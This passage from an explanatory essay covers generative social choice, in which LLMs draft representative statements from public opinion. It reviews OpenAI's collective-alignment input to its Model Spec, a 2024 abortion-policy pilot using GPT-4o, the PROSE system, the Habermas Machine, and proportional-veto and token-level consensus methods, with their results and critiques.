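He also described a process in which the public sets a chatbot's aims, for instance for when someone brings up a mental health problem, and experts turn those aims into specific rules. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya et al., 2024) tested a similar division of labour on mental health and found about 96% public agreement on the aims. Members of two other grant teams, Collective Dialogues and Case Law for AI Policy, co-wrote the paper.

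Public input had its clearest effect in 2025, on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In February, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that early findings from pilot studies with around 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications".

OpenAI published a larger account, *Collective alignment* (2025), in August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts, and an LLM ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreement, reviewed them internally, and adopted some while deferring or rejecting others. This goes beyond public relations, although the company kept the final decision.

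Part of this work resembles the 2023 pilot. In an automated version of the procedure, OpenAI used an LLM to propose changes to the Spec and the LLM ranker to test which changes brought it closer to people's preferences. But OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research, whereas a proportional slate is meant to represent disagreement. OpenAI also lists as a limitation that it never showed participants the final proposals. The 2023 pilot did show people its final slate in the validation survey, but they were not the original participants.

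The research continued in January 2026, when Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released the *CoVal* dataset. It pairs contested prompts with the criteria people used to judge the answers, so that others can see why a crowd preferred one answer to another. Scores based on these criteria also predicted how people ranked answers that were not used to build the scores. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in public feedback through collective alignment.

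The latest Model Spec, from 29 October 2026, addresses a topic similar to the pilot's. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new structure built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. The team told the people it surveyed in 2023 that chatbots did not remember past conversations, and much of the slate was about who should control such memories. No public source appears to show that OpenAI used the slate, or the method behind it, to change a model.

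## The 2024 repeat on abortion policy and later extensions

On 8 and 9 August 2024, while OpenAI was developing its own ways of collecting public input, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment on a more divisive subject, surveying US residents about abortion policy. The March 2025 revision of *Generative Social Choice* replaced the pilot on chatbot personalization with this one, and the *Journal of the ACM* published the paper in 2026.

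The paper's title stayed the same, so the two pilots are easy to mix up. Boehmer and colleagues, for example, pair the chatbot pilot with GPT-4o, a model that did not exist when the team ran that pilot.

| | Chatbot pilot | Abortion pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 1–2 November 2023 | 8–9 August 2024 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Rating scale | 0 to 4 | 0 to 6 |
| Samples matched to the US by | age, sex, race | gender, 2020 vote |
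| Rival slate | none | one, from a single prompt |
| Top two ratings (of 100 people) | 75 "perfectly", 18 "mostly" | 54 "exceptionally", 30 "excellently" |

The last row does not show whether the method got better or worse, because the scale changed. The new scale runs from "very poorly" (0) through "well" (3) to "exceptionally" (6). Fish and colleagues wanted people to distinguish a statement they generally agree with from one that matches their view in detail.

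### Changes to the method

The team recruited 110 people for each sample and removed those whose answers looked AI-written or showed almost no effort. One participant had pasted in a notice about reaching the limit of a free ChatGPT plan. The team then chose 100 of the remaining people for each sample, but younger adults were still overrepresented.

Participants in the generation sample answered four open-ended questions, including ones about where their beliefs came from and which situations they found unclear. They then summarized their position in three sentences and rated five example statements from GPT-4o.

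The team tested the discriminative queries as in 2023, by hiding one rating at a time. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. Because Process 1 uses only the order of the ratings, the team also compared pairs of predictions whose true ratings differed. GPT-4o ordered 86.7% of these pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A model could score well on this test just by predicting higher ratings for popular statements. But when both ratings in a pair were for the same statement, the figure was still 83.3%. This figure is more relevant to the step in which Process 1 picks the 20 people who like a statement most. Most of the mistakes involved ratings only one step apart.

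For the generative queries, Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for a given group but bad at finding people who could agree on one, so they used a clustering algorithm to form the groups. They drew 50 points at random from summaries of the participants' views, and GPT-4o rated how well each point fitted each participant. The algorithm then grouped participants with similar ratings across the 50 points. GPT-4o wrote a statement for each group, with instructions to satisfy the group's least satisfied member.

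The team tested the writing step on 1,000 random groups of four. In 61% of them, the generated statement had a higher minimum rating across the group than any of the four statements the members had written. A statement no better than a member's own would win 20% of the time. With four attempts per group, the best attempt won 79% of the time. GPT-4o again predicted these ratings, so the test has the same weakness as the 2023 trials, in which the model scored its own output.

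### The slate and its rival

Three of the five statements on the slate say abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. They are so alike that people in every group gave them similar ratings. The fourth says abortion should be illegal in most cases. The fifth opposes abortion as birth control but would allow it when the mother's life is in danger and, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest.

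This split roughly matches the generation sample, in which about 60 of 100 people preferred one of the two example statements in favour of broadly legal abortion. About eight preferred a limit after the first trimester, which no statement on the slate proposes. BJR doesn't guarantee a group that small a statement, because each statement represents 20 people.

The team also had GPT-4o write a rival slate from a single prompt containing everyone's full answers. This slate has two statements in favour of legal abortion, one that sets a time limit, one for a ban with exceptions and one for a total ban. The validation sample rated all ten statements in random order, and the team assigned 20 people to each statement on each slate.

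| | Process 1 | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" or "excellently" captured | 84 | 78 |
| Less than "well" captured | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

The mean rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, and the group assigned to the statement against abortion was very critical of the three in favour. Because participants did not rate everything highly, the high ratings for assigned statements are more convincing than those in the chatbot pilot, where a single generic statement pleased half the sample.

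Process 1's advantage over the single prompt is small, at 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, or six more people rating their statement in the top two levels. It is consistent, since at every level at least as many people rated their statement that high or higher under Process 1 as under the single prompt. But the comparison covers one slate from each method on one subject, and GPT-4o would write different statements if the team ran either method again.

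The last row of the table comes from a partial test of BJR. For each slate, the team looked for the largest group with a shared complaint, using the statements on the other slate as the alternatives. Both slates pass because their largest groups are smaller than the 20 people needed for a violation. The slate from Process 1 passes by a wider margin, but the test covers only five of the possible alternative statements.

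The single prompt also set a different task. It called for "five different beliefs" that as many people as possible would agree with, without specifying that each should represent a fifth of the population. Including this might have improved the result. The rival slate is arguably more useful for learning what opinions exist, since it includes the time limit and the total ban, while the slate from Process 1 better shows how common the main positions are.

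### A final vote by the participants

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on the finished slate alongside their own statements, which lets them reject the slate. If the vote reveals a BJR violation, the organiser can run the process again or choose a slate that satisfies BJR from the statements people voted on. The result is then no worse than a conventional vote on the same statements would give, even if the LLM's output was useless.

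The abortion pilot did not include this vote, although each participant had already written a suitable three-sentence statement. With 100 participants, everyone would have to rate about 100 statements. A national consultation could not ask anyone to rate every statement, so it would have to show each person only some of them. It would then face the problem of incomplete votes that Wüthrich and others studied in 2022.

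### Imperfect queries and a limit on words

Wüthrich did not co-write any of the extensions described below. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, which Niclas Boehmer wrote with Sara Fish and Ariel Procaccia, both from the original team, addresses three practical problems: LLMs make mistakes, limiting a slate to five statements does not limit its length, and most real data consists of unstructured comments rather than answers to a long survey.

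Boehmer and colleagues' process replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. They describe the aim as giving any x% of participants control of about x% of the words. With 80 participants and 160 words, each person controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters.

Their version of BJR, called cBJR (the c stands for cost), assigns people to statements in proportion to the statements' length. A group has a justified complaint under the same conditions as in BJR, except that it must control enough words for the statement it wants instead of containing n/k people. If nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would give a false impression of the balance. Under cBJR, the majority's opinion must take up nine tenths of the words.

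The process starts at the highest rating level. It asks the LLM for a statement of limited length that as many people as possible would rate at that level. If the predicted supporters together control enough words to cover the statement's length, the process adds the statement and sets aside only as many supporters as are needed to cover it. When no length yields a statement with enough support, the process moves down a level.

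Boehmer and colleagues prove how far errors in the queries weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β, the guarantee weakens by up to 2β rating levels, because the LLM can underrate a good statement and overrate the one the process picks instead. If the generative query finds a statement with only a fraction γ of the greatest possible support, a group must be 1/γ times as large before the guarantee covers it.

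Suppose that ten people would all give the same 20-word statement a 6. With perfect queries, at least one of them gets a statement that they rate 6. If predictions can be off by one level and the generative query finds only half of the possible support, the guarantee requires 20 such people, and one of them is guaranteed only a statement that they rate 4. The guarantee is weaker still if the LLM returns a statement that people like less than the query required, or searches only among statements well below the word limit.

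No process can avoid losing 2β levels in the worst case. In simulations with 60 artificial participants, the slates did much better than the worst case. But the formula does not yield a usable number for real opinions, because measuring γ requires knowing the best possible statement.

### PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues built a working version called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which uses GPT-4o and needs only some text from each person. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews, two about a birth control medication and one about an obesity medication. A fourth set contained comments by 41 people from a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky.

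The table compares PROSE with four other methods by the mean rating, from 1 to 6, of the statement representing each person. One method followed the original design, with five statements of any length. Another grouped people by the similarity of their texts and wrote one statement per group. The other two were single prompts to GPT-4o, one with everyone's texts and one with only the topic.

| | Birth control, even ratings | Birth control, uneven ratings | Obesity | Bowling Green |
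|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Clustering | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| Single prompt with texts | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| Single prompt without texts | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE has the highest mean in every column, and 14 of the 16 differences are statistically significant at the 5% level. Both exceptions are in the obesity reviews, where the prompt without any reviews came close to PROSE and did better than the prompt with reviews.

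The five-statement version did worse even though its slates were two to three times as long. Some people rated their statement very low, which suggests that five statements were not enough to cover all the opinions. PROSE does not have this problem because it can divide the words among as many statements as it needs.

The researchers had GPT-4o supply these ratings because they could not ask the original reviewers. They used a different prompt that made it reason step by step, and its ratings correlated only weakly with those PROSE had used to choose the statements. This makes it less likely that PROSE won by optimizing for its own judge, but it also leaves unclear which ratings are closer to what people think.

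PROSE's slates also violated cBJR according to this judge. Boehmer and colleagues checked 100 statements for each dataset, and between 5% and 19% of them gave some group a justified complaint against PROSE's slate. For the single prompt with texts, the range was 13% to 65%. PROSE did clearly better on this measure, but each slate took 31 to 65 minutes and about 10 to 25 million input tokens, for at most 80 people.

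### One statement for everyone

A group that has to issue a joint declaration needs a single statement that everyone can accept, rather than a slate. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a 2024 system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, aims to produce such a statement. An LLM trained for the task writes candidate statements from people's opinions, and the system predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule then picks the winner, which people can criticize before another round. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. David Parkes, who co-wrote *Generative Social Choice*, also worked on the system.

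Chooi and colleagues object that the Habermas Machine leaves the choice to a voting rule without a clear definition of common ground. They propose a definition based on the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) explains that every group may veto a share of the options proportional to its size. The core consists of the options that survive, and Moulin proved that at least one always does.

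Suppose 100 residents are choosing among ten proposals for the town centre, one of which is a full closure. A group of 45 residents can veto four proposals. If all 45 prefer the same six proposals to the closure, they can block it, even if the other 55 like it best and it would win a simple majority vote.

An LLM can write any statement, so there is no fixed list of ten. Chooi and colleagues therefore define veto power over a distribution of statements, such as those an LLM would produce if asked repeatedly. Their algorithm samples statements and participants, and with high probability returns a statement that is approximately in the core. They prove that no algorithm can do this with substantially fewer queries. The method also worked in an experiment with artificial preferences over texts.

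The guarantee depends on where the statements come from. If an LLM mostly writes variations on a full closure, they make up most of the distribution, and 45% of the residents can no longer veto them all. An organiser would therefore have to justify the choice of LLM and prompt as well as the voting rule.

Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, make a similar criticism of both the Habermas Machine and generative social choice. When an LLM writes a statement to satisfy a broad goal, nobody can see which trade-offs it makes or which parts of people's opinions it emphasizes. They call this "a new form of agenda control". The final vote that Fish and colleagues propose partly addresses this criticism, because participants can put forward statements the LLM left out.

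Blair and Larson instead apply a fairness rule while an LLM is writing. They give the LLM one participant's opinion and treat the probability it assigns to each possible next token as a measure of how well that token suits the person. In their example, one person wants solar power and the other nuclear power. The text "invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio" scores 0.56 for the first and 0.63 for the second, while "go nuclear" scores 0.20 and 0.60. The diverse portfolio is chosen because its lower score, 0.56, is higher than the 0.20 for "go nuclear".

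Long texts have too many possible continuations to check, so their best method, beam search, keeps only the four most promising partial texts at each step. They prove a fairness guarantee for a lottery over a limited set of statements, but not for a single statement. Under the lottery, no group could use its proportional share of the probability to make some of its members better off without making others in the group worse off.

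Blair and Larson compared the methods on three issues from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured perplexity for the least satisfied participant, which is lower when an LLM assigns a text a higher probability. Beam search scored 2.87, a version of the Habermas Machine that used the same LLM scored 9.67, and the original scored 15.69. But beam search directly optimizes this measure. Blair and Larson also mention a possible reason for the gap, which is that a different LLM wrote the original statements. People did not compare the statements, so the result does not show that they would prefer those from beam search.

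Blair and Larson also tested whether such probabilities predict human ratings, using data from the abortion pilot. The correlation rose as the LLM was given more of each person's opinion, but they describe it as "somewhat low" even with the full text. They report 42 participants and a scale from 1 to 5, whereas the published survey had 100 participants and a scale from 0 to 6. Their method does not remove agenda control either, since an LLM still proposes the tokens that the search can choose from. They recommend using the statements as material for discussion rather than as binding decisions.

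### From experiments to use

Much of this criticism comes from people close to the original team. Gölz and Procaccia co-wrote the work on the veto core, and Blair, who is at Harvard, has written other papers with Procaccia. Researchers outside this circle are also interested in the subject. *Social Choice with Text*, by Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues (2026), also addresses collective decisions in the era of LLMs.

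Baumeister, Berker, Boehmer and seven colleagues (2026) write in *Computational Social Choice* that researchers across the field still rarely build voting methods for a specific setting and test them there. The three main success stories they give do not include generative social choice. They are a fairer rule for participatory budgeting, software for selecting citizens' assemblies and a voting system for a blockchain.

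For high-stakes decisions, Baumeister and colleagues recommend starting with a small local trial. The Method of Equal Shares, a budgeting rule, began in Wieliczka, a small Polish city where the researchers had personal contacts. The city tried it only in a vote on environmental projects, and other cities became more open to it after that vote succeeded.
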